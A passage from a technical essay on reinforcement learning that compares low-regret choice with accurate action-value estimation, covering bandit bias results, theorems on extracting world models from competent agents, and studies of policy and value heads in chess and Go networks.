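If A fails in every early trial, a low-regret learner treats it as a bad arm and returns to it only about log n times in n rounds. The chance of k failures in a row is 0.3^k, which shrinks only as a power of n when k is proportional to log n. A learner that divides its trials equally gives A a third of the rounds, so the chance that A keeps failing shrinks exponentially in n.

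This disadvantage is usually small. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, note that after T rounds, a learner with asymptotically optimal regret picks the wrong arm with a probability of at least order 1/T. Specialised methods achieve an exponentially small probability, but 1/T may still be negligible after 10,000 rounds. Bubeck and colleagues also found that when the number of rounds is small or moderate, some low-regret learners recommend better arms than equal exploration does. Low cumulative regret also guarantees low simple regret. If the learner in the example recommends an arm at random, in proportion to how often it tried each one, its expected simple regret is 40/10,000, or 0.004. Choosing well therefore gives ample evidence about which action is best, but little about how bad the others are.

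### Bias in the averages

The learner's averages can also be systematically wrong. The standard errors in the table treat the number of trials as fixed in advance, but a bandit learner decides whether to try an arm again after seeing how it did. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian et al., 2017) proves that choosing this way makes each arm's average too low in expectation under two conditions. The first is that a better record for an arm never makes the learner less likely to pick it, all else equal. The second is that when the learner doesn't pick an arm, that arm's record doesn't affect which of the others it picks. Many common methods, including UCB variants, meet both conditions.

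Suppose the learner tries A and B once each, then gives a third trial to whichever did better, or to A if they tie. If A fails and B succeeds, A isn't tried again and its average stays at 0. If A succeeds, it gets another trial, which tends to bring its average down from 1 towards 0.70. An unlucky first trial of A is therefore less likely to be corrected than a lucky one. The formulas of Nie and colleagues give an expected average that is 0.063 too low for A and 0.036 too low for B, so the apparent gap between them is 0.073 instead of 0.10. In their simulations with a UCB method, the bias for the best action soon vanished, but worse actions could remain underestimated for a long time.

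The bias can also go the other way. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, showed that averages tend to be too high if the experiment stops sooner when results are good, or if the analyst picks the arm that looks best. If someone keeps trying C until it first succeeds, its expected average is about 0.26, although its true value is 0.10. When all these effects combine, the total bias can have either sign, so an analyst who has only the final averages can't tell whether to raise or lower them.

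If the learner chooses at random and records its probabilities, the analyst can remove the bias from the estimate of an action's average reward. The analyst divides each reward the action produced by the probability of choosing it in that round, counts rounds with other actions as 0, and averages over all rounds. The estimates are unstable for rarely chosen actions, because dividing by a small probability gives a single success a large weight.

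### Knowing the best value without knowing the best policy

A learner can sometimes estimate how well the best policy would do before finding that policy. *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* (Kong, Valiant and Brunskill, 2019) studies a bandit in which the learner sees a context before each choice, such as d measurements of a patient. Each treatment's expected reward is a weighted sum of these measurements plus a constant, with different unknown weights for each treatment. Finding a good policy generally takes a number of samples proportional to d, because each treatment has d weights to learn. The paper shows that a number proportional to √d can be enough to estimate the best policy's average reward. With 10,000 measurements, √d is 100, although the actual number of samples also depends on the number of treatments and the accuracy required.

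Their method estimates the average of the highest expected reward without working out the weights. If the measurements follow a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution, so do the treatments' expected rewards across patients. The average then depends only on each treatment's mean reward and on how the expected rewards vary together, which for three treatments is nine numbers, however large d is. In the simplest case, where the measurements are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of a treatment's expected reward is the sum of its squared weights. This sum can be estimated from two patients who received the treatment, by multiplying the product of their rewards by the sum of the products of their matching measurements. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy for a single pair. Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise, and 100 patients provide 4,950 pairs.

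The smaller sample requirement depends on strong assumptions. Kong and colleagues assumed Gaussian contexts, and they get the √d rate only if they know how the measurements vary together or can estimate this from many patient records, which need not include treatments or outcomes. *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2023) extends the √d result to other distributions, but the number of samples grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The paper's more practical method estimates only an upper limit on the best value. The paper also proves that in a plain bandit without contexts, estimating the best arm's value is no easier than finding a nearly best arm.

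Where the shortcut works, a designer can use it early on to find out whether the available treatments are good enough to be worth optimising. But it gives one number for the whole population, so it can't be used to choose a patient's treatment or judge individual actions.

### When the argument weakens

The trade-off matters less when exploration sacrifices little reward. Suppose the learner in the example picks an action at random in 5% of rounds. Each action then gets about 167 extra trials, which reduces the standard error for C from 0.07 to about 0.02. The regret rises from 40 to roughly 155, still only about 2% of the reward available. *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) describes earlier designs that similarly change standard bandit methods to sample inferior arms more often. In a simulator, bad actions may use up only computing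 time. Bubeck and colleagues make this point about Go programs, for which simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one.

In tasks with many steps, occasional random actions provide evidence about what happens when the agent departs from its policy once, which is enough to estimate action values in the states it usually visits. They provide much less evidence about states that the agent reaches only after several unusual actions. If the agent has three actions and chooses uniformly at random 5% of the time, it takes a particular action that its policy never chooses about once in 60 steps, and a particular sequence of five such actions about once in 800 million attempts.

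Data from other agents can also provide evidence about actions the expert rejects. If beginners have tried C 5,000 times, their records can be used to estimate its value with a standard error of 0.004, however rarely the expert takes it. But the records have to come from comparable situations. If doctors gave a treatment mainly to the sickest patients, its success rate will understate its value for everyone else. In tasks with many steps, the beginners' records also reflect C's value when beginners, not the expert, choose the later actions.

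Finally, the two-problem proof assumes that trials of the good arm reveal nothing about the bad one. If actions share features, and the same unknown weights determine all their rewards, trials of A can improve the estimate for C. Xie and colleagues found that seeing a separate reward for each item in the chosen set similarly improves the learner's estimates, while its regret stays of the same order. Work by Duan and colleagues, cited by Zhang and Wang, suggests that a learner may achieve the best rates for both regret and estimation if contexts are diverse enough. For example, if C is the best treatment for older patients, a learner that chooses well will often give it to them, and may be able to infer its effect on younger ones. That inference depends on the model being right about how the effect changes with age, and a learner that never gives C to younger patients collects no data that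 could correct it.

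## Whether competence at many goals implies a model that can value actions

The results so far mostly concern agents that pursue a single reward. In that case, one policy is consistent with many sets of action values, and an agent that chooses well gathers little evidence about the actions it rejects. An agent that can pursue thousands of goals has to make many more choices correctly, and some of its goals require actions it would otherwise avoid. Each further choice lets an observer rule out some ways the world might work. If only one is left, the observer knows how the world responds to each action and can try to calculate action values from that.

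*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone determine a world model. A world model here is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the probability that each state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s.

### The theorem

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The agent always sees which state it is in, and its policy is deterministic. It receives a goal instead of rewards, and either achieves the goal or fails.

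A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. The agent must achieve a chain of simple goals in order, and the number of goals in the chain is its depth. A composite goal consists of several chains, and the agent succeeds if it completes any of them. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult and engineers are easy to find, the robot should look for an engineer, so its choice gives some information about how likely each option is to succeed.

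The theorem assumes that for every composite goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time where the best policy would succeed 80% of the time. For n above 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

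When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n). Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. For P = 0.3 and goals of depth 201, the error bound is 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.065 for one with δ = 0.5.

### How the extraction works

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely action a in state s is to lead to state s′. They give the agent a composite goal with two branches, and the agent chooses one with its first action. If it begins with a, it must return to s and take a there n times, and succeeds if s′ follows at most k times. If it begins with some other action b, it must make the same n attempts, but succeeds if s′ follows more than k times.

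The opening action is only a signal. There is no time limit and the agent can always get back to s, so a competent agent makes all n attempts on either branch. The number of times s′ follows is like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, and the agent should pick the branch more likely to come true. The experimenter raises k step by step, notes the first value k\* at which the agent picks "at most k", and estimates the probability as (k\* − ½)/n.

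The table shows the choice for n = 100 attempts when the true probability is 0.30.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.377 | 0.623 | more than k |
| 29 | 0.462 | 0.538 | more than k |
| 30 | 0.549 | 0.451 | at most k |
| 31 | 0.633 | 0.367 | at most k |

A perfect agent switches at k = 30, so the estimate is 0.295. It would also switch there for any true probability between about 0.296 and 0.306, so the estimate is off by about 0.01 at most. An agent with δ = 0.2 may take the worse branch when that branch is at least 80% as likely as the better one. That holds at k = 29 and 30 but not at 28 or 31, so the agent must switch between 29 and 31. Even with δ = 0.5, it must switch between 28 and 32. With a single attempt, a perfect agent's choice shows only whether the probability is above or below one half.

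Testing every k takes about 100 questions per transition, or about seven if the experimenter halves the remaining range each time. The proof uses only these either-or goals, so the agent doesn't need to be competent at every goal of the given depth.

This procedure can get information about rejected actions because it applies only to agents that are competent at goals that require taking them. The bandit learner from the previous section, which tried C only 20 times, would not have that competence. If C failed all 20 times and the learner estimated C's chance of success at 0, it would bet on at most 3 successes in 100 attempts. If the true chance were 0.10, it would win that bet less than 1% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the trade-off between low regret and accurate estimates.

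### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

| Training steps | Mean error, goal depth 10 | Goal depth 100 | Goal depth 600 |
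|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error until the agent's limited knowledge prevents further improvement. With 10,000 steps, an agent sees each action in each state about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03. So the extraction seems to add little error.

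Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The procedure can therefore work under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes, at least in this environment. However, each agent had built a transition model from its training data and planned with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model already known to exist, but not that an agent trained without such a model acquires one.

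### Agents the theorem leaves out

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that looks only one step ahead need not have a world model, even if its policy is optimal for every goal about the next state. If all actions in a state have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever those effects are, so the policy is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 for any transition. Even an observer who knew that the actions differed would learn from the policy only which action makes a given set of states most likely.

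An agent trained for one goal reveals only a little about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an observer who initially regards all transition probabilities as equally likely and then learns which policy is optimal for one reward function. With n states and m actions, there are m^n deterministic policies. Each is optimal in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is. Learning the optimal policy therefore provides exactly n log m bits, as long as the reward is not the same in every state. For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, just enough to specify the best action in each state. A full transition model of that environment has 1,900 independent probabilities.

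It is also doubtful that real agents meet the theorem's standard for many goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any δ below 1, a deterministic agent that ignores its history and is not optimal will miss the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 1% worse than the best policy at each of 500 stages succeeds less than 1% as often overall.

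Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals whose difficulty depends on that transition. At a depth of 100, their method guarantees an error of at most 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the general theorem. The check requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so it can show where an agent's implied model is accurate but can't replace measuring the environment. In a maze with 625 states, their agent planned near-optimal routes to a key and a door at certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when the targets were a pen and paper at uncertified transitions. Lu and colleagues add that poor performance doesn't show whether the agent's model or its planning is at fault. An agent like this could judge moves well along its usual routes but poorly elsewhere.

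### Random choices and hidden states

In February 2026, Cifuentes extended the theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* to agents that choose at random and to environments they see only in part. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two branches always succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, yet nothing can be learned from its choices.

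The result for hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the agent. This is because the extraction goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make all n attempts, so the only skill it needs is to pick the likelier branch at the start. The goals also refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slowness were penalized. It does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because when all states look the same, an agent can be optimal for such goals without knowing any transition probability.

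Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses tests based on observations and so reaches a weaker conclusion about hidden states. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so low regret need not reveal the transition probabilities. But low regret does require the agent's memory to distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions. For fully observed environments, Nayebi also assumes only low average regret instead of competence at every goal, so an agent can fail some goals completely.

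Cifuentes found that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. The experimenter can offer the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the true probability of success is 0.3, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (0.343) but more likely than four (0.240). A perfect agent's two choices therefore place the probability between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

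### From a transition model to action values

By the Bellman equation, an action's value is an average over the states it might lead to:

Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [reward + γ × V(s′)]

Suppose action A from the running example leads to a good position with probability 0.6 and a poor one with probability 0.4. If the agent then succeeds 90% of the time from the good position and 40% of the time from the poor one, A is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. The extracted model provides the probabilities of reaching each position. The success rates depend on what counts as success and what the agent does next, and someone has to work them out.

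The model contains no rewards, so the evaluator must already know them. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, assumes a given reward function but notes that designing one is its own engineering problem. A robot's reward might combine success, time, energy use and safety. Two people with the same perfect model but different weights for speed and safety will get different action values. In some tasks, the reward is almost the only thing left to learn. For example, a writer knows exactly how a document will read after adding a sentence, but may not know whether the sentence improves it. To use the agent's own reward, an evaluator would have to infer it from the policy, which is usually consistent with many reward functions.

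The evaluator also needs a policy for the later actions. It can use the agent's own policy only if the agent has one for the reward in question. The theorem covers goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't, so an agent could meet its conditions without having any policy for trading speed against safety. The evaluator could instead assume the best possible policy, but it would then have to find that policy.

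Finding that policy takes computation. In an environment with 20 states, a computer can apply the Bellman equation to every state until the values settle. A system of 100 on–off switches has about 10^30 states, too many to list, though its transition rules may still be short. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a few pages and specify what each move does to the board, but not whether the move wins. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that in some families of environments, a circuit for the transitions can be exponentially smaller than one for the best action values. An agent could therefore have a complete model but no practical way to compute values from it. Rollouts avoid listing the states, but they have other drawbacks.

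Even when all three requirements are met, small errors in the model can produce large errors in the values. If a plan has 50 steps that each work with probability 0.99, it succeeds about 61% of the time. If the model estimates each probability as 0.98, its prediction is 36%. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to learn about rare outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 0.001 will probably not occur in 100 attempts, so a perfect agent bets on zero occurrences and the procedure estimates the probability as roughly 0. If that outcome would reduce reward by 1,000 units, leaving it out raises the action's estimated value by 1 unit.

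### Whether the agent can use what an experimenter extracts

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it or knows anything in a deeper sense. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the agent in such proofs as a mapping from tasks to policies, which the experimenter queries at many inputs. A table with an entry for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions if its entries were good enough. The experimenter could extract every transition probability from it, although no part of the table predicts anything. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem on agents that adapt to changes in their environment. The extraction in that theorem assumes unlimited exact queries and leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

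Still, the agent's answers to these queries are judgements of a kind, since each one correctly identifies the likelier of two outcomes. The same method can measure action values without a transition model. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between starting its task with C and taking a gamble with a known chance of success. If the agent prefers C to a gamble at 0.05 but prefers a gamble at 0.15 to C, it is treating C's value as between 0.05 and 0.15. An agent that got all such choices right would have accurate absolute values for every action, in a form that anyone could use. The shifted scores from the first section would fail this test. But most agents can't take such requests. A chess program, for example, accepts only positions, so no one can offer it a gamble instead of a move.

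Letcher and colleagues provide evidence that an experimenter can extract more information from an agent than the agent can use. They trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm to one of four positions. The agents learned action values without building a transition model. The researchers then held those values fixed in the Bellman equation and searched for the transition model that best fitted them. The agents' action values were rough, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. This may be possible because the extraction relies on how the values of neighbouring states relate to each other, and these relationships can be consistent even when the values are wrong overall.

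Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were nearly optimal for three new goals. One goal was to reach a particular joint speed, although the agent had trained only on positions and had no action values for speed. The agent contained the information needed to value actions for that goal but had no means of using it. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

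This method needs access to the agent's action values and rewards, not just its choices. The arm also moved deterministically, but with random transitions the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states. Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large environments. Even where it works, the method does not improve the agent's own judgements. To get better ones, someone has to extract the model, supply a reward and plan with the result.

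## Chess and Go networks that both choose moves and judge positions

We can learn only by measurement whether training for good choices also produces accurate values, and chess and Go programs are convenient to measure. Many of them use a neural network with two outputs: a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the result of the game from the current position. A move's effect on the board is certain, so the value of a move is the value of the position it leads to. A program can therefore play using either output alone, by choosing the most probable move under the policy or the move that leads to the position with the best value. Chess also has engines such as Stockfish, whose evaluations are accurate enough to use in place of the true values.

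### AlphaGo's separate networks

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion 5–0 in 2015, used separate networks to choose moves and judge positions. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. They then improved a copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more likely if it won the game and less likely if it lost. The improved policy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

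The full program used a policy network to suggest moves to a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. The weaker policy, trained to imitate humans, worked better in this role than the stronger one, trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans pick from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. If they are right, the stronger policy was better at picking the best move but gave less information about which other moves were worth searching.

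The value network helped the search more when it was trained to predict the results of the stronger policy's games rather than the weaker policy's. Silver and colleagues first trained a value network on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network mostly memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. They then had the stronger policy play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each, which gave errors of 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

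The strong policy thus led to good values, but only after it had played millions of games and a second network had learned to predict the results. This fits the extraction reading better than the by-product reading. The value network was consistently more accurate than rollouts played by a fast but much weaker policy. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as the average of many rollouts played by the stronger policy, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

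### Policy play and value play from one network

Later programs merged the two networks. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project based on the same design, use most of their layers for both tasks. Two small output modules, called heads, then produce the move probabilities and a value. Leela's policy head learns to match how often a tree search tried each move, and its value head learns to predict a win, draw or loss.

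Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, used a network's policy and value heads as separate players. Policy play runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability. Value play runs the network on the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the best value. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, and Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, made the same comparison with other networks. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above another scores about 64% against them. The puzzles are 10,000 positions from the chess site Lichess, and a player must find every move of the solution to solve one.

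| Network | Rating: policy play | Rating: value play | Puzzles: policy play | Puzzles: value play | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 56.1% | 82.0% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 88.6% | 95.9% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| CF-240M | 2347 | 2385 | 93.5% | 97.6% | Monroe and Chalmers |
| Leela-CNN | 2096 | 2168 | 82.1% | 92.5% | Monroe and colleagues |
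| Leela-CF | 2374 | 2466 | 93.5% | 97.2% | Monroe and colleagues |

Value play is stronger in every row, by 38 to 215 points, with a margin of error of 10 to 40 points on each rating. Ratings from different studies are only roughly comparable because the tournaments differed. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* reports a similar pattern on harder puzzles, where solving by value is typically about 150 Elo points stronger than solving by policy.

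Value play uses much more computation than policy play, so we can't conclude that the values are simply better than the choices. Monroe and Chalmers put it at about 20 times as much, because value play runs the network once for each legal move. On the hardware that Ruoss and colleagues used, policy play with Leela took 4 milliseconds per move and value play took 117. A tree search that used both heads took about as long as value play and reached a rating of 2858.

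Value play is also an easier task because the network receives the board after each possible move, while in policy play it has to work out the consequences of all the moves from the current board alone. The quality of the network matters too. Leela-CF's policy outplays the older Leela-CNN's value play by about 200 points with 3% of the computation.

The value head's estimates are also based on stronger play than either player can produce. Leela-CF learned values from games in which both sides searched 600 positions per move. Without search, the network may win less often from a position that a searching player would win 90% of the time. Value play still works because the moves that are best for a searching player are usually good for the network too.

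### Training on moves or on values

Ruoss and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more directly by using separate networks of the same design. They took positions from Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning from each position and after each legal move. One network learned to predict the value of a move, another learned to predict the value of a position, and a third learned to predict only which move Stockfish rated highest. The first two played by choosing the move with the best predicted value.

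Kendall's τ measures how well each network ranked the moves. It is the share of pairs of legal moves ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one would score 0. The last two columns show ratings relative to the move-imitation network.

| Network learned to predict | Found best move | Kendall's τ | Puzzles solved | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
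|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 63.0% | 0.259 | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 58.5% | 0.215 | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 56.7% | 0.116 | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The imitation network found the best of about 30 legal moves more than half the time, not far behind the others. But its τ of 0.116 means that, ignoring ties, it put only about 56% of move pairs in the right order, little better than chance. The network trained on move values got about 63% right. So in this case, training on choices produced a network that could often pick the best action but could barely rank the rest. Even the best τ is low, probably in part because many moves are almost equally good and Stockfish, given 0.05 seconds per move, orders them somewhat arbitrarily.

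The move-value network's large lead came mostly from having more data. Each position provides one best move and one position value but about 30 move values, so the same games gave this network about 30 times as many examples. When Ruoss and colleagues gave each network 40 million examples, the networks trained on move values and position values played equally well. The move-value network still ranked moves best, which makes sense because its examples included the bad moves.

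The imitation network remained about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect the best move alone contains less information than a value, since it leaves out how close the other moves were in quality. They expect training on a full distribution over Stockfish's moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this.

### Dithering in won positions

A network with accurate values can also choose badly. Ruoss and colleagues noticed this in games that their move-value networks were winning easily. They had counted every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning and sorted the percentages into 128 equal bins. In one game, a network could force mate in three moves or in five. Both options fell into the top bin, and the network chose the slower one.

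That would have been harmless if the network had stuck to the five-move plan. But its input contained no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch to a different plan on every turn. Each extra move brings a small chance of a mistake, and a network that keeps switching may draw or even lose a game it could have won in three moves.

The values were correct. Without discounting, a mate in five and a mate in three are both worth exactly 1 because both are certain wins, so the action gap is zero. An agent can therefore take a top-valued move every time and never finish the game. The earlier guarantee that accurate values lead to good choices assumed a discount factor below 1, which makes slower wins worth less. With a factor of 0.99 per move, the mate in five would be worth about 2% less than the mate in three.

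The rules of chess limit this, because a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. Exact values would fall as such a draw approached, but the network had no record of earlier positions, so it could not account for repetitions. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a check for moves that would complete a repetition. They also let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever the network rated all five above 99%.

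Dithering may help explain why their largest network reached a rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. Humans tend to resign hopeless positions, whereas programs play on, so the network has to complete the win. The same value estimates would have been adequate for just judging which side was winning.

### Puzzle accuracy and playing strength

Even choosing good moves involves more than one ability. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (August 2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski took a Leela network that matches Leela-CF and trained it further in several ways, each for 2,000 steps. They then tested policy play on 100,000 puzzles and in games.

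As a control, Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy directly on the solutions to other puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, and on the hardest puzzles from 60% to 68%, by far the largest gains in the study. But its rating fell by 258 points, and in 1,000 games against the original network it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. They attribute the fall to training on a fixed set of outside positions instead of positions from the network's own games. Most positions in a game, unlike those in puzzles, have no decisive move.

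The other copies learned by playing against themselves. Their puzzle accuracy rose by 0.15 to 1.05 percentage points, while their ratings changed by between −6 and +17 points, with margins of about 8. Of these copies, the one with the highest puzzle accuracy was no stronger than the original. In a more extreme version with a very large bonus for randomness, a copy still solved 83% of a smaller puzzle set but lost 933 of 1,000 games. The puzzle columns of the earlier table may therefore be weak evidence of playing strength. With CF-240M, for example, value play cuts the puzzle failure rate from 6.5% to 2.4% but adds only 38 rating points.

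Miłosz and colleagues also examined why the original network failed some puzzles and found that its two heads often disagreed. In one position, a queen sacrifice forces mate. The value head gave a 100% expected score after the sacrifice and at most 62% after the alternatives, but the policy head ranked the sacrifice third. In five of the six positions they illustrate, the value head rated the winning move 17 to 50 percentage points above the move the policy head chose. In the sixth, it gave the winning knight sacrifice the lowest score of the candidates, 3% against 6–7%. The six positions come from puzzles that one retrained copy solved and another did not, so they don't show how often the value head is right when the heads disagree.

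Across all the positions where retraining corrected the policy's choice, the value head's estimated chance of winning before the move exceeded its estimated chance of losing by a median of only 0.02. In the illustrated positions, the value head usually indicated a win only when given the board after the winning move. This supports the suspicion that much of value play's advantage comes from looking one move ahead.

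Retraining could correct a wrong choice only when the original policy had already given the right move a reasonable probability. The original policy had ranked the right move second in 71% of the positions where it chose wrongly, and the copy trained with the authors' preferred method corrected 29% of these. That copy corrected none of the 390 positions where the right move had a probability below 5%. The copies learned only from moves they tried, so a move the policy almost never played was unlikely to become more probable, even if the value head would have rated the result highly.

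### Move probabilities as evaluations

The same experiments show that a policy's probabilities can carry little information about the values of moves. Miłosz and colleagues counted how many openings, each consisting of two moves by each side, are needed to cover 95% of what a policy would play. The original network needed about 22,000 of the 197,281 legal openings, while a copy trained by self-play with nothing to keep its choices varied needed only one. Yet the two had practically the same rating when both always played their most likely move. Converting the copy's probabilities into values with the log-ratio formula would make nearly every first move except its most likely one look terrible, although many are about equally good.

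*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer mismatch in Leela's policy. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The policy gave this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for another queen move. Nothing can be worth more than checkmate, so the log-ratio formula gets the order wrong at any temperature. Such lapses are rare. Miłosz and colleagues found that the network solved 99.94% of 20,000 mate-in-one positions.

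Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's low probability to a white pawn near White's own king. They had broken the network's computation down into thousands of features, internal signals that respond to particular patterns on the board. When they suppressed the feature that detects this pawn, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. They attribute this to the network giving too much weight to defence. Whether or not that explanation is right, the pawn changed the move's probability threefold even though it has no effect on the move's value.

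They also compared the features behind the policy's two most likely moves in many positions. For each move, they took the 100 features that most influenced its probability. On average, only 7% of all the features in the two sets were common to both. This average was below 2% in positions where the policy strongly preferred one move, and highest, at 14%, when both moves started from the same square.

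The policy therefore seems to build up support for each move largely separately. It could still estimate values along the way, with a separate estimate for each move, but there is no sign of a single internal evaluation used for all the moves. The study covers one network, and the features it uses only approximate that network's computation.

### What joint training hides

This evidence doesn't settle whether a network trained only to choose moves would also learn to evaluate positions accurately, because the developers of AlphaZero and Leela trained the value head to predict game results. The value head's accuracy shows only that one network can learn to do both.

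The shared layers make it hard to separate what a network learned from choosing moves from what it learned from judging positions. In one of the last layers of Leela's network, Lin and colleagues found some features that mark the squares of the likeliest move and others that respond when the predicted value is very high or very low. Training on moves and training on results both adjusted these layers, so each may have helped shape both kinds of feature. Leela's policy head was also trained to imitate a search that relied on a value head, and in the self-play experiments of Miłosz and colleagues, the value head's estimates determined which moves became more likely. In both cases, the policy's skill comes partly from value estimates.

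A cleaner experiment would train a network on moves alone, freeze its layers, and then train a small additional output to predict values from them. If this output predicted values much better than the same output added to an untrained network, learning to choose moves would have left usable information about values in the layers. AlphaGo's separate policy network and the imitation network of Ruoss and colleagues would both suit this test, but the published comparisons measure only how well these networks choose or rank moves.

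A network's layers can also contain information that its outputs don't show. Miłosz and colleagues cite a study of a smaller Leela network in which the middle layers often identified a winning move, but the final layer replaced it with a safer one. The researchers could restore most of these winning moves by changing the network's internal signals.

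## How accurate the value estimates of successful reinforcement learners are

Chess engines' evaluations can stand in for true values, but most reinforcement learners have no comparable reference. Many train both a policy and a critic that estimates values, and researchers can test the critic's estimates. Many successful agents have critics with large errors, even though the critic is where accurate values would be most expected. The critics of language models can often predict which answers are likely to be right, but they are close to chance at distinguishing the steps in an answer that helped from those that did harm.

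### Actor-critic training

An actor-critic method trains a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates state values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to a system from 1983 that learned to balance a pole. After each action, the method computes

error = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

A positive error means the action turned out better than the critic predicted, so the method raises the critic's estimate for the current state and makes the action more likely. A negative error has the opposite effects. If the critic's values are exact, the error on average equals the action's advantage, so the agent gets useful feedback on an action long before the final reward arrives.

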